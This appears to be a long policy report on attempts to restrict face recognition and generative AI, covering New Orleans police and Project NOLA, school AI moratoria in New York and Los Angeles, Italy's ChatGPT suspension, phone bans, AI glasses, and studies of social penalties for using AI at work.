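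Meanwhile, officers were receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, had founded in 2009. It had access to about 5,000 cameras on private buildings, and about 200 of them could recognise faces. From early 2023, the face recognition cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software found a match, an app on officers' phones showed the person's name and location.

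Project NOLA claimed its face-recognition cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The Post could not verify this number but found that at least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council, and most of the detailed police reports the Post obtained did not mention face recognition.

The Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts after a captain questioned whether they were legal. The suspension began in the district that includes the French Quarter and extended to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

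The cameras kept scanning, and in August 2025 Lagarde said that automatic alerts still went to the US Marshals, two other federal agencies and a state police unit that patrols New Orleans (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). The city's ordinance does not bind those agencies, so a state trooper could act on an alert in a street where a city officer could not.

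City police also continued to receive information. Lagarde told NPR in December that Project NOLA kept track of whom the department was looking for and sent it "unsolicited" tips, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* He also tracked some people on his own initiative because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

Two New Orleans council members had proposed to legalise live face recognition for finding missing persons and for 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The proposal would have let the police contract with Project NOLA or build their own system. It banned use for immigration enforcement, but a new state law made it a crime for local officials to refuse federal immigration agents' requests, so opponents argued that the city could not keep this promise. One sponsor withdrew the proposal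 in August 2025, saying it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

Project NOLA's cameras were still scanning faces in the summer of 2026, according to *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a highly critical article in Current Affairs. New Orleans made two decisions about police technology that August, neither of which restricted Project NOLA. The council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, as *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) describes. On 31 August the city said it would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for policing technology in return for help with deportations and other priorities. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No."* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that local activists had campaigned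 against applying.

Milwaukee's police had considered giving private companies 2.5 million jail booking photographs in exchange for search licences. In February 2026, after a heated public hearing, the department banned face recognition for the time being. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes the hearing.

### Routes around the rules

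Each way around a ban would need a different remedy.

| Route | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency | Leander's searches for Austin | Require officers to record how they identified each suspect, and penalise violations |
| A private supplier | Project NOLA's tips to New Orleans police | Apply the ban to outside tips, or to businesses as Portland did |
| An officer's own app | Project NOLA's alerts on officers' phones | Forbid unapproved software and inspect work phones |
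| An exception in the text | Pittsburgh's clause on other governments' databases | Remove the exception, or pass a state or federal rule |

The app made Project NOLA, a private supplier, much harder for the city to control. A police department normally has to buy software, which gives the city council a chance to object. New Orleans had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing, so officers could install the app without any public decision.

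A ban on using outside matches is also hard for police to obey. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police may struggle to tell whether a tip came from face recognition. A shop's security guard may give them a name without explaining how he got it.

Police can also switch to software that does not analyse faces. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* describes a tool called Track, which follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Most limits on police identification technology do not cover Track because it does not use biometric data. Switching to such tools could leave people no better protected than before the ban.

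### The case for letting police use it

New Orleans police and their supporters argue that live alerts find dangerous people quickly. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's system identified two of them in the French Quarter minutes after the alarm, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*. Officers soon caught both. *Face Value* also credits the cameras with helping police track the man who killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day and establish that he had acted alone. Ordinary footage might have been enough for both tasks. An independent review of the attack recommended several new police tools, but not face recognition.

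Kirkpatrick wants the city to run its own live system, with a ban on identifying people at protests. She argues that the public cannot protect its privacy if a private company runs the system. The lawful procedure is slow, and investigators complained that it often produced no match. It led to only one arrest, which may mean that the safeguards kept a useful tool from working, or that the tool seldom helps with still images.

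Jason Williams, the city's district attorney, compared Lagarde's tips to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The comparison fits unsolicited tips better than it fits how some officers worked with Lagarde. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the thief. Lagarde used face recognition to find a possible name, and after police obtained a warrant, he put the man on the watch list. The cameras detected the man a few days later and officers arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft, which suggests that the match was right, but the police report did not mention face recognition. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video.

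Individual successes do not show how often the software was wrong. The Post counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested because of face recognition by May 2025. Coda Story reported that when New Orleans debated lifting its ban in 2022, council member Lesli Harris complained that the police had no data showing that the tool "leads to arrests, admissions or clearances".

### Comparisons between cities

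A few researchers have tried to measure how the bans affected crime and policing. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, by about the same amount across races and genders. This supports the police case, but most of the bans date from 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic and other reforms were also changing police work. Austin's resolution, for example, also restricted chokeholds, tear gas and no-knock warrants.

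*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, used difference-in-differences to study crime after eight Massachusetts municipalities passed bans. Most types of crime showed no statistically significant change. Property damage rose and motor vehicle theft fell, but testing many types of crime often produces one or two apparent changes by chance.

Other studies compare cities whose police use face recognition with cities whose police do not. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It linked adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with larger reductions in cities that adopted it earlier, and found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by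 Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, used 2016 data from 1,136 cities and linked police use to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. Data from a single year cannot show whether the gap widened after police began using the software.

None of these comparisons measures how many searches police made. If officers in cities with bans kept getting matches from neighbouring police departments, the studies would understate the effect of giving up the technology. If police had rarely used it before a ban, a large fall in clearance rates probably had another cause. Even the 34 arrests that Project NOLA claimed over about two years would hardly change the clearance rate of a city with thousands of crimes a year.

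## Schools, courts and venues that have barred AI

A school district can enforce a ban on AI more directly than a city council can, because it owns its pupils' laptops and runs the network, and so can block a chatbot without anyone's cooperation. Councils rely on the police to report their own searches. The two largest American districts, New York City and Los Angeles, have now blocked chatbots twice.

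### The first blocks and their reversal

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Los Angeles school district blocked it that December. New York followed in January 2023, as did Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland. The blocks did not last (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the head of the Los Angeles district said it was considering a more permissive policy. According to K-12 Dive, Los Angeles later let pupils aged 13 and over use approved tools if they had completed lessons on digital citizenship.

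In March 2026 New York proposed to stay permissive, with a traffic-light system that put almost all pupils' uses of AI in the yellow category and left the decision to each teacher. Parents protested, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

### The rules for 2026–27

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. It covers pupils from the city's classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of the city's pupils.

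High school students in New York City's public schools must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them may also join one of five pilots, which are limited to five classes per school and supervised by a trained teacher. The school system's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out how much students are expected to use each tool.

| Tool | Purpose | Expected use per pupil |
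|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step coaching in mathematics | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Assignments in several subjects, including checks of AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
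| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

The policy exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, tools that pupils need while learning English, and supervised use in career courses such as computer science. It bans companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a pupil moves up a year.

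Later the same day, the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils, but only on district-owned laptops and tablets. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the decision surprised even school board members. Parents who had come to a committee meeting to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches to thank the district.

Neither the Los Angeles nor the New York school district gave compliance figures with its announcement. Los Angeles may be able to produce some, because its filtering software, Lightspeed, records how long pupils spend in each app. But a pupil who switches from a blocked laptop to her own phone would look the same in those records as one who stopped using AI. In New York, a coalition of students, parents, teachers and officials will assess the moratorium and the pilots and report in April 2027.

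### Arguments for banning AI and for teaching its use

Many teachers think chatbots let pupils skip the effort that helps them learn. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. Fifty-four percent said AI makes critical thinking harder to develop, and 57 percent said it makes pupils' knowledge harder to gauge.

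Parents who support bans also object that schools are trying out an unproven product on children. One parent told campaigners that today's children are "the guinea pig generation". This concern has some support. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported in January 2026 that Google's chatbot Gemini often gave a kindergartner and a high school senior similar answers to similar questions about emotional support, and that it tended to miss warning signs of psychosis.

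Other parents object to the cost. Sandra Martinez Roe, the mother of a fourth-grader in Los Angeles, told Education Week (2026) that the district should pay for more nurses, therapists and teaching assistants instead.

Opponents of the bans worry about fairness. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York principal who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called his old district's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He argues that better-off children will learn to use AI at home and poor children will fall behind (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's schools, told Walker that sweeping bans could remove tools that help pupils with special needs or limited English.

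Brizard is probably right that blocking AI on school laptops affects poor children most, since some of them have no other computer. The block harms them if they would have used a chatbot as a patient tutor, for example to learn fractions, but protects them if they would have had it write their essays. In the second case, better-off children who have AI at home learn less. Walker mentions studies in which AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

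New York keeps AI from younger children but teaches older ones about it, so the two sides are closer than the word "ban" suggests. Some supporters of the moratorium think even teaching older students about AI goes too far. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that the restrictions should cover high school students because teenagers are especially likely to treat a chatbot as a therapist. The head of Tech:NYC, a technology trade group, welcomed the career courses but asked the city to give high school students more time with AI.

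### How AI gets past a school's block

At the start of 2023, most pupils who used a chatbot went to a single website, which a school could block. Since then, companies have added generative AI to software that schools already use, which makes it harder to block. Examples in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) include Google Search, PowerPoint, the design program Canva, translation apps and programs that read text aloud. Many word processors and operating systems now also offer to rewrite whatever the user has typed.

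A school that blocks Google Search to get rid of its AI summaries also loses the search results. Los Angeles instead told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but pupils who look something up can hardly avoid reading them.

Schools can also ask a supplier to switch off only the AI features. New York is doing this with about 38 products and will drop any product whose AI it cannot disconnect. This takes continual checking, because suppliers can change their products at any time. In August 2026 Google opened Gemini in Google Classroom, a platform for assignments, to pupils of all ages, after limiting it to those 18 and over. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, quotes the head of an online safety company who says administrators must play "whack-a-mole" to keep track of where pupils can use it.

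Google replied that it had announced the change in June and that districts can turn Gemini off. Gemini stayed off in districts that had already disabled it for pupils. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for pupils aged 13 or over. These defaults matter because a busy district may never change them.

A district may also change its mind about a tool when the tool changes. In March 2026 the Boulder Valley district in Colorado blocked ChatGPT over an adult mode and a group chat function that staff could not monitor, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026).

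Even a perfect block on school equipment would not cover pupils' phones. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Jiang that nearly all his students could already use Gemini on their phones. The Los Angeles school district has no policy against using AI for schoolwork on a personal device and cannot prevent it, although its filter still works if the pupil signs in with a district account.

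Keeping AI out of homework is even harder, because teachers can't see pupils do it. Schools can have pupils write graded essays by hand in class. This makes the grades fairer but does not restore the practice pupils lose if a chatbot does their homework.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group wary of AI, calls it "a lazy argument" that schools should not try to ban AI because it is in everything. A partial block can still keep chatbots out of most lessons, and a large district that refuses to buy a product because it includes AI gives the maker a reason to offer a version without it. But a block at school does not help teachers determine whether a pupil used AI to write an essay at home.

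### The limits of detecting AI text

AI detectors estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text, partly from how predictable its wording is. Unlike saliva tests for smoking, they do not look for a trace that only the banned activity leaves. They may therefore flag a careful pupil who writes predictable sentences, or miss one who rewords a chatbot's text.

OpenAI released its own detector of AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later because it was not accurate enough. In the company's tests, it flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and 9 percent of human-written ones. If a teacher ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them written by a chatbot, it would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 honest essays, so most of the pupils it flagged would be innocent.

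A better detector would make fewer mistakes but would still flag some innocent pupils. If it caught 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest ones, it would flag 18 guilty pupils and one or two innocent ones. The teacher would not know which were which, and an innocent pupil would struggle to prove that she wrote her own essay.

Detectors are more useful for comparing large groups of texts, because a researcher does not need every text to be classified correctly. If a detector makes the same kinds of errors before and after a ban, a fall in the share of texts it flags can show that people used AI less. Researchers used this method to study Italy's suspension of ChatGPT.

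### What happened when Italy suspended ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after the company responded to its concerns. The ban covered the whole country rather than a particular setting. But it began suddenly, and researchers had records of people's work from before and after it, which they lack for most bans on AI.

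*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied financial analysts, who write reports on companies and forecast their earnings. AI-detection measures indicated that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The number of forecasts fell more among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, which makes the ban a more likely cause.

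Other researchers studied programmers who use GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The site dates each change, so researchers can measure how much public work someone does in a day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered. This figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a given day, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

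The researchers later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they could not easily spot.

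Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. This is a good reason to prefer their estimate of the ban's overall effect, but it does not fully explain why beginners seemed to gain in one study and lose in the other. GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT, so neither team could check whether the beginners whose output changed had been relying on it.

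Many Italians looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another country. On the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index of search interest, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians who connected through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent that week.

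These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT. Someone who searches for a VPN may not install one, and people use Tor for many other purposes. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which could be why AI use among analysts fell even though the ban was easy to evade at home. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, remained available, so the studies measured the loss of ChatGPT alone. AI now writes far more of the world's code than in 2023, so a similar suspension would probably disrupt programmers much more.

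### School phone bans and total use

None of the Italian studies looked at children or at how much people used AI outside work. The closest evidence on whether a school ban reduces a pupil's total use of a technology comes from bans on mobile phones.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Regional Health – Europe) studied 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools. Twenty of the schools banned recreational phone use and ten allowed it at least some of the time. Pupils at schools with a ban spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school time, including about 32 minutes less on social media. But their total phone use on weekdays and at weekends did not differ clearly from that of pupils at the other schools.

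Pupils may therefore have made up the lost time after school, much as smokers at schools with a smoking ban may have smoked before and after lessons. The study compared different schools at one time, rather than the same schools before and after a ban, so other differences between the schools could also have affected the results. Most of the bans were also fairly weak, since 16 of the 20 schools let pupils keep their phones in their bags, switched off.

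Stricter bans greatly reduce phone use at school. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied American schools that make pupils seal their phones in magnetically locked pouches. About 4,600 schools in the data used these pouches, according to The 74's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study* (2026). Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61 to 13 percent, according to Whiteboard Advisors. Location signals from phones on school grounds also fell, which supports the teachers' reports, but the signals do not measure what pupils did with their phones in the evening.

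Removing phones from the classroom had little effect on marks. In the American schools with pouches, average test scores hardly changed. They rose slightly in high schools, mainly in mathematics, and fell slightly in middle schools. The English study found no clear difference in attainment either.

Florida had somewhat better results. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a large urban district that banned phones for the whole school day. They compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Test scores improved significantly in the second year. According to AEI, the researchers attributed a gain of 1.1 percentile points to the ban, enough to move an average pupil from 50th to about 49th in a group of 100. About half the gain came from better attendance. Allcott and colleagues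 found little effect on attendance nationally, so the Florida result may not apply elsewhere.

Results for wellbeing depend on when researchers measure it. Zaske (2026), in *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, reports that in the first year with phone pouches, pupils' wellbeing fell and schools recorded more disciplinary incidents. By the third year, wellbeing was higher than before the pouches and discipline problems had returned to their earlier level. In Florida, suspensions rose at first and returned to their previous level a year later, after what Figlio described to The Hechinger Report as "a rocky start".

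The English study found no clear difference in wellbeing. On a scale from 14 to 70, pupils at schools with a ban scored about half a point lower. The confidence interval ran from 2.1 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so a ban is unlikely to provide a benefit of three points, the smallest the researchers considered important. Commenting on the study in *Smartphone use and mental health*, Weiss and Bonell (2025) add that there is little evidence that spending less time on social media improves mental health.

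A district evaluating its AI ban should therefore measure pupils' AI use at home as well as at school, and wait more than a year before judging the results. New York's April 2027 report will come too early to show whether the moratorium follows the same pattern as the pouches. Phone bans could also help enforce AI bans, because a pupil whose phone is in a locked pouch can't use a chatbot on it during a lesson.

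### AI glasses

Some institutions now ban AI glasses because of the AI inside them. The glasses have a built-in camera, microphone and assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer sees. In *Some Places Have Already Banned AI Glasses*, Parvez (2026) reported in November that courtrooms, schools and theatres were among the places that had barred them over safety and privacy concerns.

A ban on AI glasses is easier to enforce than a ban on software because staff can see the glasses. A teacher can ask a pupil to take them off before an exam, and a court officer can keep them outside, without knowing which AI model they use or whether they are switched on. Other people in the room can also notice them and object.

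This advantage will shrink as AI glasses come to look more like ordinary ones. Staff would then have to inspect every pair, which takes time at a crowded theatre. A ban on the device also affects people doing nothing wrong. Someone whose AI glasses have prescription lenses needs a spare pair to see the stage, and a blind visitor to a court may depend on AI glasses to read the signs. If the court makes an exception for her, it has to trust her not to record the witnesses.

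## Experiments and surveys on social disapproval of AI use

A theatre usher may notice AI glasses, but a manager usually can't tell that an employee wrote a report with a chatbot, so the employee decides whether to say so. In most experiments, people who disclose their AI use lose some respect or trust, though they may lose little among colleagues who use AI themselves.

### How people judge colleagues who use AI

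Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Reif became interested in the subject after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how others might react, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

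The team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes three experiments. In the first, employees expected to look lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, participants did judge AI users to be lazier and less competent than employees who had other help or none. In the third, a hiring task in which participants had money at stake, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

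In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people consistently trusted someone less if that person admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

If being found out would lose an employee twice as much trust as admitting she used AI, she loses less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. For a chatbot-written email, that chance is probably much lower.

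Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants counted emojis in five pictures, and most of them could click a button to see a correct answer from AI. Another 491 people in the UK could then spend part of a 40p endowment to reduce the £1 bonus of someone who had got all five right. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and they gained nothing. On average, they destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus if the person had not used AI and 36 percent if the person had used it for every picture.

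Counting emojis requires little besides effort, so someone who clicks a button for the answer earns the bonus with almost no work. An employee who uses AI to check a contract might provoke less resentment. The type of task does seem to matter. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticised AI use much less for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social ones. For example, a best man who has a chatbot write his speech may seem not to care about the couple, even if the speech is good.

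### Whether the penalty fades as AI spreads

By February 2026, half of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 people reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). If people disapprove of AI use because it is unfamiliar, the disapproval should weaken as more of them try it.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had 1,026 software engineers review identical code. Those who believed the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

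The study took place at a large Chinese technology company where only 41 percent of engineers had adopted AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* that the whole penalty for using AI came from reviewers who had not adopted it. Among these reviewers, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations, enough to put an average AI user below about two-thirds of the engineers who had worked without AI. Among reviewers who had adopted AI, it was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero.

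Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft in late 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. Almost 98 percent of these reviewers used AI to write code. They did rate identical code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it, so the experiment could detect bias.

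The AI label may have been easy to miss, because it appeared in a short note with the code. Some reviewers clearly saw it, since 12 percent of written reviews of AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3 percent of the others. But Butler and colleagues did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the label, and they did not preregister the study. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its engineers are unusually sympathetic to AI use.

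Neither study proves that using AI makes people more tolerant of it. Engineers who already approved of AI may have adopted it first, in which case the remaining critics might not change their minds when they start using it. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was weaker, but did not disappear, among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with the AI users. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which also does not fit a simple account in which disapproval fades as people become familiar with AI.

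Disapproval of AI use may therefore fade within a profession while its clients still object. Disapproval also seems weakest in workplaces where nearly everyone uses AI, which is where a campaign to reduce AI use would need it most.

### Hidden use at work

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's global survey *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57 percent of employees said they had used AI without being open about it, for example by presenting its output as their own or avoiding telling anyone.

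The survey also covered breaches of company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into a public AI tool. Such behaviour was most common among employees whose organisation banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 33 percent where there was no policy. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

The 67 percent figure is weak evidence for that conclusion because it appears to cover only employees who use AI. If a ban cut the number of AI users in an office from 60 to six, and four of those six uploaded company files against the rules, the figure would still be 67 percent, even though the ban had stopped 90 percent of users.

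KPMG sells advice on AI, but *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports an independent survey on the same subject, covering about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. About 6 percent said their employer banned chatbots, while 43 percent said their employer encouraged them. Where employers banned chatbots, the share of workers who reported having used one for work was roughly a third of the baseline rate, so some workers evidently ignored the bans.

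Even this figure could be too high or too low. The question covered past use, so some of the workers may have stopped when the ban began. Others may not have reported their use, because Statistics Denmark sent the invitations and the researchers could link the answers to official records. Men were still more likely than women to report using chatbots under a ban, and the gap was about 80 percent of its usual size. If women obey such bans more often, they also lose more of the benefit of using chatbots.

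Interviews help explain why people hide their AI use. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others would tell colleagues but not clients. A lecturer felt the opposite pressure and would not tell colleagues who were "in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers have a particular reason to hide their use, because their future work depends on clients' reviews.

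### Less use, or less admitted use

Norms can control AI use only if disapproval changes what people do. As with smoking, a fall in reported use may mean only that fewer people admit to it, and AI use is much easier to hide than smoking, which leaves a smell.

In a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60 percent said they used AI tools, but 90 percent thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Alex Kale, one of the researchers, suspects that students are ashamed to admit their own use. They may also overestimate other people's use, since a chatbot open on a classmate's laptop is easier to notice than an essay written without one. *Underreporting of AI use*, the paper based on this survey, notes that estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points.

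Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* raises the possibility that employees exaggerate their AI use instead if their company wants them to use it.

A *list experiment* estimates how many people have done something without identifying which of them did it. Researchers show half the participants a list of, for example, four ordinary activities and ask how many they have done, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus cheating with AI. If the first group averages 2.0 activities and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of participants have cheated with AI. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions had revealed.

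To find out how social disapproval affects AI use, researchers would have to expose a randomly chosen group to it, then measure both how much people use AI and how much use they admit to. An employer could give 1,000 staff an AI tool that logs each use, and send a randomly chosen half a message saying that colleagues think less of reports written with AI. A month later, researchers would compare each group's logs with its survey answers. The table gives invented results for this experiment.

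| Group | Logged use | Admitted use |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 60% | 50% |
| Message, if disapproval reduces use | 40% | 30% |
| Message, if disapproval only makes people hide use | 60% | 30% |

The survey alone would show 30 percent in both of the last two cases, so the researchers would need the logs to tell them apart. The logs would miss staff who switched to a chatbot on their own phones, so the researchers might add a list experiment or have people do some of the work in a supervised room. They would also need consent to record use, but would have to avoid reminding staff of the recording just before the survey, since few people lie about something they know is on record.

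Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran an important part of this experiment, though it is unclear whether anyone has run all of it. He hired 450 American freelancers to identify blurred images. After each guess, they saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 85 percent of the time, and could switch to its answer. A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and a good rating improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

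Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when they knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, and in 26.2 percent when they knew she would also see how often they had switched. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. They switched less often even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI help.

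Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, the workers penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

Expected disapproval can therefore make people use AI less, with some loss in the quality of their work. But Almog's freelancers could not hide what they did, and he did not ask them to report it. An employee with a chatbot on her phone can hide her use more easily than she can give it up. Niszczota and Grützner had some participants report their own AI use, but only to provide targets for the people deciding whom to punish, so their experiment also does not show whether expected disapproval leads people to hide their use.

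### Taboos, labels and published limits

Some people are trying to build norms about AI deliberately. Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, argues that cultures use taboos to protect people from temptations they cannot resist alone. He offers five tentative ones:

- Don't send people raw chatbot output. Explain the idea in your own words.
- Don't ask for more attention than you give, for example by having AI expand a few points into a long document.
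- Don't give bots human-like names.
- Don't promote a project until at least two people are working on it.
- Don't require workers or students to automate what they do.

The first two forbid ways of treating other people and do not restrict private use. Schneider describes a young software developer who asked a senior colleague for feedback and got a reply pasted from a chatbot. The developer could see what had happened and object without monitoring the colleague's computer. The colleague could still disguise the next reply by rewording it, but would at least have to read it.

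The last taboo would put pressure on employers, many of whom now encourage AI use. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Schneider warns that people have enforced taboos with great cruelty and sometimes forget what a taboo is for. He wants the consequences of breaking one to be compassionate and moderate, but thinks a taboo with no consequences would not work.

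Labels for human-made work reward people for avoiding AI instead of shaming those who use it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. The Guild permits minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking, and relies largely on the author's word because software cannot reliably detect AI text.

Readers may put little trust in a label that relies on the writer's word. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants destroyed 9.7 percent of a person's bonus when records showed that the person had not used AI, and 11.5 percent when the person only said so. The difference is small, and the experiment drew more attention to AI use than a book cover would. The result still suggests that honest writers would benefit from some independent check, such as dated drafts.

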